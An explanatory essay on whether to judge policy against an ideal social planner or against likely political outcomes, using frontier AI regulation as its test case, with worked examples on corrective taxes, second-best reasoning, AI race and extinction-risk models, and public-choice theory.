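# Judging policy against an ideal planner or against likely political results, with frontier AI rules as the test case

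## What a policy is compared with

In policy evaluation, a baseline is the situation an analyst compares a policy's results with. The number of lives a speed limit saves depends on whether the baseline is an unrestricted road, a lower limit that most drivers would ignore, or a road with a police car at every bend. Economists and political theorists disagree about which baseline should decide whether a government acts. The disagreement matters most where the possible harm is large and the government's competence is in doubt. Both conditions hold for rules on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time).

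The usual argument for government action starts from an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision behind it. Factory smoke is the standard example. Similarly, a company that releases an AI model useful to criminals may keep all of the revenue but bear only some of the damage, so it will probably spend less on precautions than the people at risk would want. Economists call it market failure when private incentives lead to an outcome worse than the best attainable one. They define the best attainable outcome, or planner optimum, as the one a social planner would choose. This planner is an imaginary decision-maker who cares only about social welfare and can carry out any policy that the resources and information in the economic model allow.

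No country has a social planner. Legislators amend bills, lobbyists press for exemptions, agencies run short of staff, and judges strike rules down. Public choice is the study of how voters, politicians, officials and lobbies respond to incentives, much as economics studies buyers and sellers. Its scholars write about government failure, in which public action leaves society worse off than a feasible alternative would, or misses its aim at needless cost.

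A licensing rule, for example, forbids training or releasing an AI system until an authority approves it. An ideal planner's licensing office would block dangerous systems and approve safe ones. An office set up by a real legislature might do some of that, but it might also keep out small competitors of the firms that lobbied for it. Two people can accept both descriptions and still disagree about licensing because one is thinking of the planner's office and the other of the legislature's.

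### Two questions in one word

Discussions of "the baseline" tend to conflate two choices. The first is whether to judge the proposal as drafted or as it turns out after amendment, enforcement, lobbying, litigation and later change. Nobody knows in advance how all that will go, so the later version is a range of possibilities, and the expected political outcome is the average of their results, weighted by probability.

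The other choice is what to compare the policy with. It can be compared with the planner optimum, or with the no-action baseline, a forecast of the world if the policy is not adopted, including whatever other policies would then follow. It can also be compared with another real institution, such as a liability regime under which victims sue AI developers after harm occurs.

The complaint that economists judge policy "by an ideal standard" might mean that they assume a rule will be executed flawlessly, or that they condemn any arrangement that falls short of perfection. These are different mistakes (if they are mistakes), and they can bias the verdict on a policy in opposite directions. A proposal looks better than it is if we assume flawless execution. But requiring it to reach the planner optimum rules out nearly everything, including many measures that would improve on doing nothing.

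### Ideal and real markets, ideal and real governments

Markets can also be ideal or real. In an ideal market, developers pay for all the harm they cause, buyers know what they are buying, and everyone affected can bargain at no expense. Pairing each kind of market with each kind of government gives four comparisons.

| | Ideal government | Real government |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal market | Two imaginary institutions. Either could reach the planner optimum, so there is little to choose between them. | Unfair, in favour of the market: a textbook market against a government with all its faults. |
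| Real market | Unfair, in favour of the state: a market with all its faults against a textbook government. | Fair: two imperfect institutions, each as it would really work. |

Analysts trained on models of market failure can easily slip into comparing a real market with an ideal government. They find an externality, identify the tax or rule that would remove it, and recommend government action without asking whether the government would adopt that tax or rule. Harold Demsetz named this the nirvana approach in a 1969 essay, which the blog Conversable Economist excerpts. Arthur Pigou, the economist after whom corrective taxes on externalities are named, had already warned against it in *The Economics of Welfare*. Where self-interest misdirects resources, he wrote, there is a "prima facie case for public intervention", but the case remains prima facie until someone has examined what public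 bodies are fit to do. He expected them to suffer from ignorance, sectional pressure and "personal corruption by private interest". Drawing on American studies of city utilities, he described companies that kept a permanent lobby and paid for politicians' campaigns.

The opposite mistake is to compare an ideal market with a real government. A critic lists the delays, favouritism and empire-building to expect from a regulator, then compares it with a market whose members already take every worthwhile precaution. An opponent of AI licensing makes this mistake by describing the drawbacks of a licensing office in detail while assuming that developers in a race would restrain themselves, or that courts would compensate every victim promptly and for free.

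Comparing a real market with a real government (comparative institutional analysis, in the jargon) is more work, since it takes two forecasts, and it has no built-in winner. Pigou himself went on from his warning to a fairly optimistic conclusion. Elected councils, he thought, had four drawbacks as managers or controllers of industry:

- voters chose their members for other purposes;
- membership kept changing, which encouraged policies that looked no further than the next election;
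- their boundaries had nothing to do with the industry's;
- they were open to electoral pressure.

Pigou thought that specially appointed commissions with long terms could overcome all four, and that intervention had therefore become worthwhile in conditions that would not have justified it earlier. Economists who later studied regulatory capture, the steering of regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry or another organised group, doubted that appointed commissions escape pressure so easily. Pigou's way of framing the question still holds despite this doubt, because the quality of "real government" varies with the country, the period and the design of the agency, and an analyst has to find out how good it is in the case at hand.

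### A worked example

Suppose that without any rule, a class of AI systems will do $100 billion in expected harm. A well-designed rule, carried out as designed, would cut that harm by 70% and cost $20 billion in compliance, administration and forgone products. The planner optimum is then a total loss of $50 billion, made up of $30 billion in remaining harm and the $20 billion cost. But as the rule passes through the legislature and the agency, it gains exemptions and loses inspectors, so it cuts harm by only 30%. Paperwork and protection for incumbents raise its cost to $45 billion. The total loss is now $70 billion plus $45 billion, or $115 billion.

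The rule halves society's losses as drafted, but as enacted it is worse than having no rule. Two analysts could agree on every property of the AI systems and on both sets of figures, yet give opposite advice because one is judging the draft and the other the enacted version.

They would stop disagreeing if they thought the danger was greater. Write *H* for the harm without a rule. The enacted version leaves a total of 0.7*H* + 45, which is less than *H* only when *H* exceeds 150. At an *H* of 200 it comes to 185, and the enacted version passes too. The drafted version leaves 0.3*H* + 20 and passes once *H* exceeds about 29. So the choice of version reverses the verdict when *H* lies between roughly 29 and 150. Outside that band, both versions give the same answer to the question of whether the rule beats inaction. (This assumes that the percentages and costs stay put as *H* grows. If higher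 stakes attracted heavier lobbying, the threshold of 150 would move up.)

The comparator matters as well as the version. Add a liability regime that, as courts would really run it, cuts harm by 20% and costs 5:

| Total of remaining harm and cost | Harm of 100 without a rule | Harm of 200 without a rule |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 200 |
| Rule as drafted | 50 | 80 |
| Rule as enacted | 115 | 185 |
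| Liability regime | 85 | 165 |

At a harm of 200, the enacted rule does better than inaction by 15 and worse than liability by 20. It would do better than liability only at a harm above 400. An adviser who compared the rule only with inaction would recommend it at 200 and, if liability is actually available, miss the better option.

The gap between a rule and the planner optimum is a poor guide to whether to adopt the rule. The enacted rule falls 65 short of the optimum at a harm of 100 and 105 short at a harm of 200, even though it is worth adopting only at the higher harm. An analyst can still use the optimum as a benchmark by measuring every option against it, a use that Demsetz allowed. At a harm of 100, inaction falls 50 short and the enacted rule 65, which ranks them the same way as comparing them directly. An analyst goes wrong by measuring only the market's shortfall of 50 and inferring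 that whatever rule the legislature passes must be an improvement.

The figure of 115 is also more definite than any real forecast would be. Suppose the legislature might pass the drafted version intact, with probability *p*, and would otherwise pass the bad one. The expected total is 50*p* + 115(1 − *p*), which is below 100 once *p* exceeds 23%. So a person who accepts all the other figures could still back the rule at a harm of 100 if they thought it had a one-in-four chance of passing intact. If the bill might also fail altogether, and failure would change nothing, the expected gain or loss from proposing it would be smaller but have the same sign.

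### The baseline in official practice

Governments that require cost-benefit analysis have to choose what to compare a rule with, and the US federal government chose a forecast of the world without the rule. In Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the review of draft regulations, instructs agencies to describe that world and measure costs and benefits against it. Agencies address market failure separately, when they explain why federal action is needed, and they do not have to show that the rule achieves the outcome an ideal planner would choose.

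The September 2003 version of Circular A-4 is in force again. OMB replaced it in November 2023 with a new version, which covered proposed rules from March 2024 and most remaining final rules from January 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In an executive order of 31 January 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump told OMB to revoke the new version and restore the 2003 text. OMB did so in February, according to Susan Dudley, who once headed the OMB office that reviews rules. A year later, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) still described the 2023 version as rescinded.

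The back-and-forth changed little about the choice of baseline. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) compared the 2003 circular with the draft of its replacement and found that in both, OMB encouraged a no-action baseline and listed similar factors for agencies to consider. The two texts differed on rules that Congress has already passed a law calling for. An agency can compare such a rule with the world before the statute, or with a world in which the statute already applies (a "post-statutory" baseline). The second comparison leaves out costs and benefits that follow from the statute itself. Under the 2003 text, an agency may use the post-statutory baseline to assess the parts of a rule where it has discretion, if it can separate them out. In the 2023 draft, OMB tied it to rules that mostly restate what a statute already requires.

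Agencies have not always done this well. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, scored the baselines in 72 rules from 2008 to 2010 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average was 2.4. Four rules scored zero because the baseline was unclear or absent, and fifteen scored one because the agency asserted a baseline without supporting evidence. The scores are old, and they show only that agencies' practice can fall short of official guidance.

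A no-action forecast also settles only what the rule is compared with. An agency can still assume that its own rule will be fully obeyed and never amended, and so compare a real market with something close to an ideal government. The circular also covers only agencies' regulations. Congress doesn't have to do such an analysis before it votes on a bill, so much of the politics that turned 50 into 115 in the example may be over before an agency starts its analysis.

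### Why the forecast is political

Forecasting the world without a rule is partly a technical matter, but the forecaster also has to assume something about existing laws and how far people will obey them. In its 2010 guidelines for economic analysis, the US Environmental Protection Agency advised that one baseline, or description of the world without the rule, is usually enough. It added that analysts may need more than one, including one that assumes full compliance, where nobody knows how well firms comply with existing rules. The choice of baseline can end up in court. The law firm Nossaman's *California Court Complicates Environmental Baseline Determinations* describes a case in which judges upheld an air-quality baseline that left out cuts in truck and bus emissions that a regulation required but that had not yet happened. Including those cuts would have made the air in the baseline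 cleaner.

The forecaster also has to guess what other people would do. Earthjustice, an environmental group that takes a side in disputes over fossil-fuel projects, objects that US agencies reviewing these projects habitually assume that if they refuse one, someone else will supply the fuel, so approval adds little to emissions. Earthjustice concedes that comparing a project with a counterfactual is not wrong in itself. But this particular assumption is convenient for those who favor approval, because if substitution is complete, no single refusal does any good. People can easily make the same assumption about how rival companies and countries would respond to a frontier AI rule, and whoever estimates how fully those rivals would fill the gap largely determines whether the rule is judged worthwhile.

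The no-action baseline also depends on what governments would do next. In the example, where the harm is 100, suppose that if a national rule fails, individual states will pass conflicting rules that cost 20 and prevent nothing. The no-action total rises from 100 to 120, so the enacted rule, at 115, is now better than no action. The only thing that has changed is the analyst's prediction about state legislatures. Anyone who uses this baseline is therefore forecasting politics, including an analyst who would rather judge only the rule as drafted.

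The people who make these forecasts work for a president and follow guidance that presidents rewrite. E&E News' *Trump’s 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp* reported that the 2023 circular had given more weight to the benefits of federal rules, in line with President Biden's climate policy, and that conservatives celebrated its withdrawal. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, see a tension in every administration since Reagan's between neutral analysis and OMB's job of advancing the president's priorities.

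What counts as an effect can matter as much as the baseline. Standard cost-benefit analysis treats a payment from one party to another as no net cost or benefit. *Reforming regulation* (Leiserson 2026) gives an example. In 2024 the US Treasury announced measures against a tax-avoidance strategy used by large partnerships, and expected them to raise more than $100 billion over a decade. When the Trump administration moved to reverse part of the package, its analysis left out the lost revenue because it was a transfer, and found only one material effect, a saving of $163 million in paperwork.

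Recent changes do more than adjust the forecast. The 1993 executive order requiring that benefits justify costs remains in effect, but the January 2025 order also requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal for each new one and to offset the new rule's costs. Fraas and colleagues argue that agencies must now, in effect, compare a rule's costs with cost savings instead of with its benefits, and that an October 2025 OMB memo drops the analysis altogether for some repeals. For the invented AI rule, a cost-only test would count the drafted version's cost of 20 or the enacted version's cost of 45, but not the harm that either prevents, so the drafted version would count as a burden at any level of danger. Some real AI rules might escape the requirement, since Trump exempted regulations issued with respect to a national security function of the United States.

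## The social planner's optimum as the standard

US agencies compare a rule with a forecast of the world without it, but most of the economic theory behind regulation starts from the planner's optimum. To find it, an economist sets up a planner problem, which consists of a welfare function and constraints. The welfare function turns what happens to everyone into a single score. The simplest one adds up benefits in dollars and subtracts costs, no matter who gets them, while others give extra weight to the poor or count people not yet born. The constraints are limits on what is possible, such as the number of workers and chips, what the technology can do, and sometimes what the planner can know. The optimum is the possible policy that scores highest. Politics isn't normally among the constraints, although some economists build models that include self-interested politicians.

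### The corrective tax

The planner problem explains why economists so often recommend taxing harmful activities. Suppose competing developers sell *q* units of an AI service that also helps criminals break into other people's computers. Write *B* for the total benefit to buyers, *C* for the developers' costs and *D* for the damage to outsiders, all of which depend on *q*. Welfare is *B* − *C* − *D*. The planner expands the service until the last unit adds exactly as much benefit as cost:

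*B′* = *C′* + *D′*

The prime marks the change due to one more unit. *C′* is the private marginal cost, and *C′* + *D′* is the social marginal cost. Developers who don't pay for the damage expand until *B′* = *C′*, which is past the planner's quantity. A tax of *t* per unit makes them stop where *B′* = *C′* + *t*. So if the government sets *t* equal to *D′* at the planner's quantity, developers stop where the planner would.

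To put numbers on this, let buyers value the *q*th unit at 100 − *q* dollars, and let each unit cost 20 to supply and do 30 of damage. Without a tax, competition drives the price down to 20 and buyers take 80 units. The planner would stop at 50 units, where the last one is worth its social cost of 50. A tax of 30 raises the price to 50, and buyers cut back to 50 units. Welfare rises from 800 to 1,250. (The tax revenue is a transfer, so it doesn't change the total.)

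The tax doesn't have to be exactly right to help. At a third of the correct rate, 10 instead of 30, buyers take 70 units and welfare rises to 1,050. That achieves more than half of the possible gain, because the first units buyers give up are the ones that do the most harm relative to their value.

Because the damage per unit is constant here, the government would need to know only that damage to set the tax, not demand or developers' costs. But with AI it isn't obvious what to count as a unit. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys taxes on corporate profits, on AI services and on specific AI activities. The difficulties it lists include measurement, leakage (activity moving out of the tax's reach) and lost innovation. None of these taxes falls directly on damage. A tax on computing power, for instance, would charge a drug designer and a burglar the same amount per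 chip.

Pigou made the case for such taxes in words, and later economists supplied the mathematics. Medema (2006), in *Pigou's "Prima Facie Case"*, argues that they separated theory from practice less than Pigou had. They proved that correctly chosen taxes and subsidies would restore the optimum, and came to treat this as a reason for governments to adopt them. In a 1935 lecture, Pigou had compared economics to physiology, which discovers what drugs do, and contrasted it with medicine, which prescribes them.

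### The theorem of the second best

The tax in the example restores the optimum because nothing else is wrong with the market. A planner problem usually yields a list of conditions that the optimum has to meet, such as a price equal to social marginal cost in every market. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that if something prevents one of these conditions from holding, the best attainable outcome will generally violate the others too. A situation that meets more of the conditions therefore isn't necessarily better than one that meets fewer.

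If a monopolist sells the same AI service, it restricts supply to keep the price up, and with these numbers it sells 40 units at a price of 60. The optimum now requires both competition and a tax of 30. The table gives the quantity and welfare under each combination.

| | No tax | Tax of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 40 units, welfare 1,200 | 25 units, welfare 937.5 |
| Competition | 80 units, welfare 800 | 50 units, welfare 1,250 |

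Making both repairs raises welfare by 50. Making either one alone lowers it a lot, because the monopolist's restriction was already preventing most of the harmful use. If nobody can break up the monopoly, the best policy is a subsidy of 20 per unit, which raises output from 40 to 50. An economist who knew only that the service was harmful would have recommended a tax instead.

The phrase "moving towards the optimum" is ambiguous. It can mean that welfare gets closer to its maximum, which is an improvement by definition, but you have to forecast a policy's results to know whether it will achieve this. It can also mean that policy looks more like the planner's policy, which may do harm, so a legislature that adopts half of a planner's package can't assume that it will get half of the benefit.

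A version of this problem arises in AI. Economists usually favour competition, but Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that consolidation among AI firms can improve welfare in some circumstances. In their model, firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spreading the same total resources over more firms in the model leads the industry to put a larger share into speed and raises the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives. Breaking up a leading developer could therefore correct one market failure while aggravating a more serious one.

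A partial reform can still work well under the theorem, as the tax of 10 did in the competitive market. The result depends on whether the remaining failure interacts with the one being repaired, and finding that out requires studying the particular market.

### How fast to adopt a technology that may prove disastrous

Several economists have solved planner problems for AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and some sectors can't switch back. The planner starts with a probability that a disaster is coming and lowers it with each year that passes without one.

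Waiting slows growth somewhat but reduces the number of sectors that could be stuck. The planner therefore adopts the technology first where the damage would be smallest, and moves on to more dangerous sectors as a disaster comes to seem less likely. In the paper's numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Its yearly damage would be between one and five times the output of each affected sector, and half of the sectors would be stuck. On these assumptions, 20 years without a disaster lower the probability to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one.

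At 3.8% growth it takes almost 60 years. A better technology spreads more slowly in the model because a more powerful technology also does more damage. Future output also matters more relative to present output when growth is fast, so a few years' delay is a small loss compared with being stuck in a disaster. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses, and faster growth speeds up adoption.

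Private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. In the paper's illustration, a firm bears the square root of the social damage, so it loses about 1.7 times the sector's output when society loses three times that output. Applying the paper's adoption condition with the slower growth rate, I calculate that such a firm would wait about 27 years instead of the socially optimal 35 or so.

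The tax that closes this gap has the same logic as the tax of 30. For each sector it equals

*μλη* (*δ* − *γ*) *Q* / (*ρ* − *g*)

Here *μλ* is the chance of a disaster in the coming year, *η* is the chance that the sector will be stuck, and *δ* − *γ* is the damage that the firm ignores, per unit of the technology's quality *Q*. Dividing by the interest rate *ρ* minus the growth rate *g* adds up that damage over all future years. For the sector just described, the initial tax is about 45% of output at the slower growth rate and over 300% at the faster one. The tax rises as the technology gets more powerful and falls as a disaster comes to seem less likely.

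Acemoglu and Lensman assume a government that can set a different tax for every sector and keep revising it. They acknowledge that this takes detailed information. Without it, the government could set a single tax for all sectors, but that would only delay adoption, not change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. That's a problem if firms bear little of the harm from the most dangerous uses. Their example is AI-made disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy and profitable for social media companies. Banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date would do better than leaving firms alone.

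Even the ban requires officials to know which sectors those are. The paper treats this as reasonable and points to the EU's proposed AI Act, which sorted uses by risk. But sorting uses into a few categories is much easier than estimating the amount of damage in each sector, as the full set of taxes requires.

The very long delays also depend on the model's assumption that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people mostly discover misuse by seeing it happen, society learns less by waiting, and there is a case for trying the technology early in a few sectors. The paper raises this possibility but leaves it for later work.

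### Growth against extinction

In that model the worst outcome is a permanent loss of output. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) considers a technology that might kill everyone. In the simple version, using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner decides how many years to use the AI.

Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the value of the growth it brings exceeds that of the expected loss of life. Jones measures the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. In the United States the multiple is about 6, since officials' figures imply about $250,000 for a year of life and people consume about $40,000 a year. The planner stops the AI when the multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, that happens at 10. With a 2% risk the stopping point is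 5, so the planner never starts the AI because the multiple is already higher.

With a 1% risk, the planner's choice depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount to their welfare whether they start out rich or poor. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a coefficient of 2, extra consumption loses its value faster, and the planner stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

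In a richer version, society faces the risk of extinction once, when it adopts AI. If it survives, it gets faster growth forever and perhaps longer lives. The table gives the highest risk of extinction the planner would accept.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
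| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

For the more risk-averse planners, halving the death rate matters far more than infinite wealth. Longer life is the same kind of good as the life at risk, so it doesn't lose its value as people get richer. *The Economics of p(doom) (2025)* finds a similar split between planners. Those with a risk-aversion coefficient above 1 tolerate very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

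Jones calls the 1% and 2% risks "completely made up" and intends the models to show which considerations matter. One consideration, Jones observes, is that poorer people would accept bigger gambles for higher living standards than richer people would. The planner has one coefficient and one level of consumption, so the model leaves out this disagreement, which a real government would have to settle. That makes it awkward to treat the planner's answer as society's. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and admits that many people would disagree.

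As for who would stop the AI, the planner simply does. Jones explicitly sets aside "the important issue of how that could be achieved".

### How much to spend on safety

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) assumes that AI will be built. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. How much of that to spend depends on how much risk the money would remove.

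In the baseline case, the chance of extinction over the next decade is 1%. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, for a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

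The inputs are guesses, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. But in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. The simulations drew extinction risks from between 0% and 2%, so the average is of little use to somebody who thinks the risk is far outside this range.

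The decision-maker here is a representative agent, an imaginary person who stands for the whole population. This person decides how much to spend, and the money goes to safety. Nobody has to raise a tax, choose which laboratories get grants, or stop one country from leaving another to pay.

### Pacing a race

The most recent models describe behavior within the AI industry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* models two rivals, either of which could cause a catastrophe that ruins both. Suppose that deploying a system costs 10, that it works safely with a probability of 80%, and that a catastrophe would cost each company 100. In a winner-takes-all race, a leader that counts only its own ruin deploys once the prize is worth more than 37.5. The planner also counts the rival's ruin and waits for a prize of 62.5. The leader therefore deploys too early, even though it accounts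 for the risk to itself and isn't careless.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI at close to 1% while delaying development by no more than 12 months. The 12-month limit represents the lead over a foreign rival. In the paper, a lab divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to go from AI that automates all software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. That figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

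Without any protection, the final system would exceed the risk ceiling by a factor of 57, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. With all computing power on safety, this takes about 17 of the 30 months available, at the productivity Gan fits to the forecasters' judgments. The two promises are therefore compatible only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the forecasters think, and nobody has measured its productivity.

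Gan proposes that the lab put everything into safety at first and then follow its original path. Available computing power quadruples in a year, so a lab that starts a year late can keep to its old schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. When safety research is barely productive enough for both promises to hold under this policy, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services.

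Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks who should give up the computing power for extra safety research. If customers do, and the lab does most of the safety research early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Whether taking computing power from customers sacrifices less depends on how much they could use once research on stronger models ends, and on how much that research was using. Based on one leading lab's 2026 accounts, Gan calculates that the computing power should come from research on stronger models instead. A change in one company's accounts could therefore reverse even an all-powerful planner's instructions.

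In both papers, the regulator commits to a rule in advance and can see how the lab uses its computing power. To enforce the risk ceiling, the regulator also needs outside assessors to report the monthly chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. The rival appears only as the 12-month limit and makes no decisions in the model.

Koh (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, assumes a less informed regulator, who doesn't know what a company wants or how it learns about the danger. The company may also not care enough about harm to others. Under these assumptions, a cap on how much the company can scale up its technology in a given time, adjusted as events unfold, gives the best guarantee against the worst case. It is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never later want to abandon. This addresses one political problem, that regulators break their promises, but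 someone still has to set and enforce the cap.

Slower development isn't always safer. In Gan's model, a slowdown prolongs exposure to existing systems. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue more generally that standing still isn't safe once dangerous technology exists, since progress can bring protective technology and makes society richer and more willing to pay for safety. They find that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero, and may be high.

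### The optimum as a diagnostic tool

There are good reasons to work out Gan's schedule and Acemoglu and Lensman's taxes, even though nobody expects a government to follow either exactly. These reasons are separate from the philosophical case for ideals that nobody will achieve.

A planner model shows the source of the problem. In Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, the tax is proportional to the damage that firms ignore. If liability law already made firms pay for all of that damage, the tax would be zero however dangerous the technology was. An advocate of the tax therefore has to show that firms don't pay for all the damage, not just that AI is dangerous. The race model identifies a different source, harm to rivals, which a company can cause even while guarding carefully against its own ruin.

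The optimum also limits what any policy can achieve. In the competitive market for the AI service, the optimum is worth 450 more than doing nothing, so a tax office that costs 500 to run isn't worth having, even if it sets the tax perfectly. This argument needs no forecast of politics, provided that the model describes the market correctly. A planner model can therefore support inaction more directly than action. When one of Jones's simulations gives zero as the best amount to spend, a less competent spender with the same options has no reason to spend more.

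Without the optimum, it is also hard to see how much harm politics does. In the earlier example of a rule that loses inspectors and gains exemptions, total losses were 50 as drafted and 115 as enacted. Weaker protection accounts for 40 of the 65 difference, and extra paperwork and favours to incumbents account for the other 25. From that breakdown, a reformer can see that repairing either fault alone would bring losses below the 100 under no rule, as long as the repair didn't make the other fault worse. A reformer who knew only that the enacted rule was worse than no rule might have given up on it.

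Pigou defended abstract work on similar grounds. Medema reports that Pigou valued economics mainly for its practical results but thought the more theoretical investigations sometimes yield the most in the end.

But this isn't enough to show that a particular government should act. As Pigou warned, that also depends on the public authorities. We can know that the optimum is worth 1,250 and the untaxed market 800 without knowing whether the tax a legislature passes will leave welfare at 1,050 or at 600.

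In Jones's spending model, the best amount to spend on AI safety can depend heavily on how well the government spends it. At the end of the paper, he asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue to fund safety research, and leaves the question open. If Congress accepted every number in his baseline case but four-fifths of the money went to projects that did nothing for safety, even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of protection. The best amount to spend would then drop from 15.8% of GDP to zero.

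## The public-choice case for judging rules by their likely political results

Whether officials would really waste four-fifths of a safety budget depends partly on what they, the politicians above them and the lobbies around them stand to gain. Public-choice scholars study those gains, and many of them think economists should judge a rule by what politics will probably make of it. Their argument runs roughly like this:

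1. People in government respond to incentives, as people in markets do.
2. Political incentives pull policy away from social welfare in ways that an analyst can predict.
3. A government should intervene only if the likely result beats the feasible alternatives, including doing nothing.
4. So a market failure doesn't justify intervention by itself.

The conclusion is modest. Concluding that governments should usually leave markets alone would also require knowing that political distortions are usually worse than the market failures they accompany, and nothing on the list establishes that. Hardly anyone denies that intervention should do better than the alternatives, although people disagree about which alternatives are feasible. Most of the dispute is about incentives and how much they distort policy.

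### The same people in both places

James Buchanan won the 1986 Nobel prize in economics for his work on public choice. Buchanan (2003), in *Public Choice*, recalls that after the Second World War, Western governments were allocating between a third and a half of national output while economists studied almost nothing but markets. Welfare economists listed the ways markets fell short of an ideal and assumed that political corrections would work perfectly. Buchanan responded by asking, "failure in comparison with what?" He called his alternative "politics without romance", the title of a lecture he gave in Vienna in 1978.

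Econlib's introduction to public choice uses the term "behavioral symmetry" for the assumption that people have the same mixture of motives in the legislature as in the shop. This doesn't imply that politicians are crooks. It means that shoppers don't become selfless when they vote, and a businessman doesn't become all-knowing when he joins a regulatory commission. If people do behave differently in politics and in markets, an analyst should first look for the explanation in the rules. For example, someone who buys the worse of two cars has to drive it, but a single vote almost never changes who governs, so a voter has less reason to study the choice.

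Buchanan largely accepts the objection that many people go into public service because they care about the public. He concedes that the economic model of behavior predicts less well in politics than in markets, and that people in political roles may act partly on their idea of the general interest. He insists only that they still respond to ordinary incentives, which is a much weaker claim than saying that officials maximize their own income, and much easier to defend.

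Symmetry can even make voters more generous than shoppers. In the theory of expressive voting, which the introductory pages of Buchanan's *Politics as Public Choice* describe, the polling booth is a cheap place to be altruistic. Suppose a tax would cost you $1,000 and your vote has one chance in a million of deciding whether it passes. Voting for the tax then costs you a tenth of a cent on average, so you might happily vote for it even if you would never give $1,000 to charity. (Spite is just as cheap.)

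There is also a problem with Buchanan's remedy, which was to restrain everyday politics with constitutional rules. Somebody has to defend those rules against the people who would profit from bending them. *Romance or No Romance?*, a 2016 article on Buchanan's debt to Adam Smith and David Hume, *Romance or No Romance?* (2016), contends that this takes an ethical attitude, so Buchanan let a little romance back in. And if some people will defend a constitution on principle, it is hard to rule out an inspector who enforces a safety rule on principle. How many such inspectors an agency attracts and keeps is something to find out, not something to assume. (Taken to the extreme, the claim about incentives would also cover economists and the officials they advise, which leads to a puzzle known as the determinacy paradox.)

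### Concentrated gains and dispersed costs

Incentives in politics do damage mainly because the people affected by a policy don't all push equally hard. Pigou had already noticed this, writing that a "loud-voiced part" of an authority's constituents could easily outweigh the whole if it organised for votes. Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), explained which groups manage to organise.

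Suppose ten equal firms want a restriction on imports. It would raise their combined profits by $100 million and cost 100 million consumers $2 each, so society would lose $100 million overall. If $1 million of lobbying raises the chance of getting the restriction by 20 percentage points, each firm's expected gain is $2 million, so any one of them would pay the full $1 million even if the other nine contributed nothing.

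If consumers could lower the chance by the same 20 points for the same $1 million, together they would save $40 million on average. But a consumer who gives $10 to the campaign can expect to get back only about four ten-thousandths of a cent. Most people won't even find out that the restriction exists, and it costs each of them too little to make finding out worth the effort.

The number of firms matters as well as the money at stake. If 10,000 small firms shared the same $100 million, the lobbying campaign would be worth only $2,000 to each, and every firm would prefer to let the others pay. Olson explained large lobbies by arguing that they recruit members by selling them something else, such as insurance or a trade journal. Nobody had tested this theory when Stigler discussed it in 1971.

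Even perfectly informed voters can vote for wasteful spending. Gordon Tullock, Buchanan's co-author, imagined farmers who vote on repairing each other's roads at everyone's expense. Say there are 100 farmers, and each repair costs 10 but is worth only 6 to the farmer who uses the road, so no repair is worth making. If 51 farmers agree to repair only their own roads, each of them gains 6 and pays 5.1 in tax. They win the vote, and the community spends 510 on repairs worth 306.

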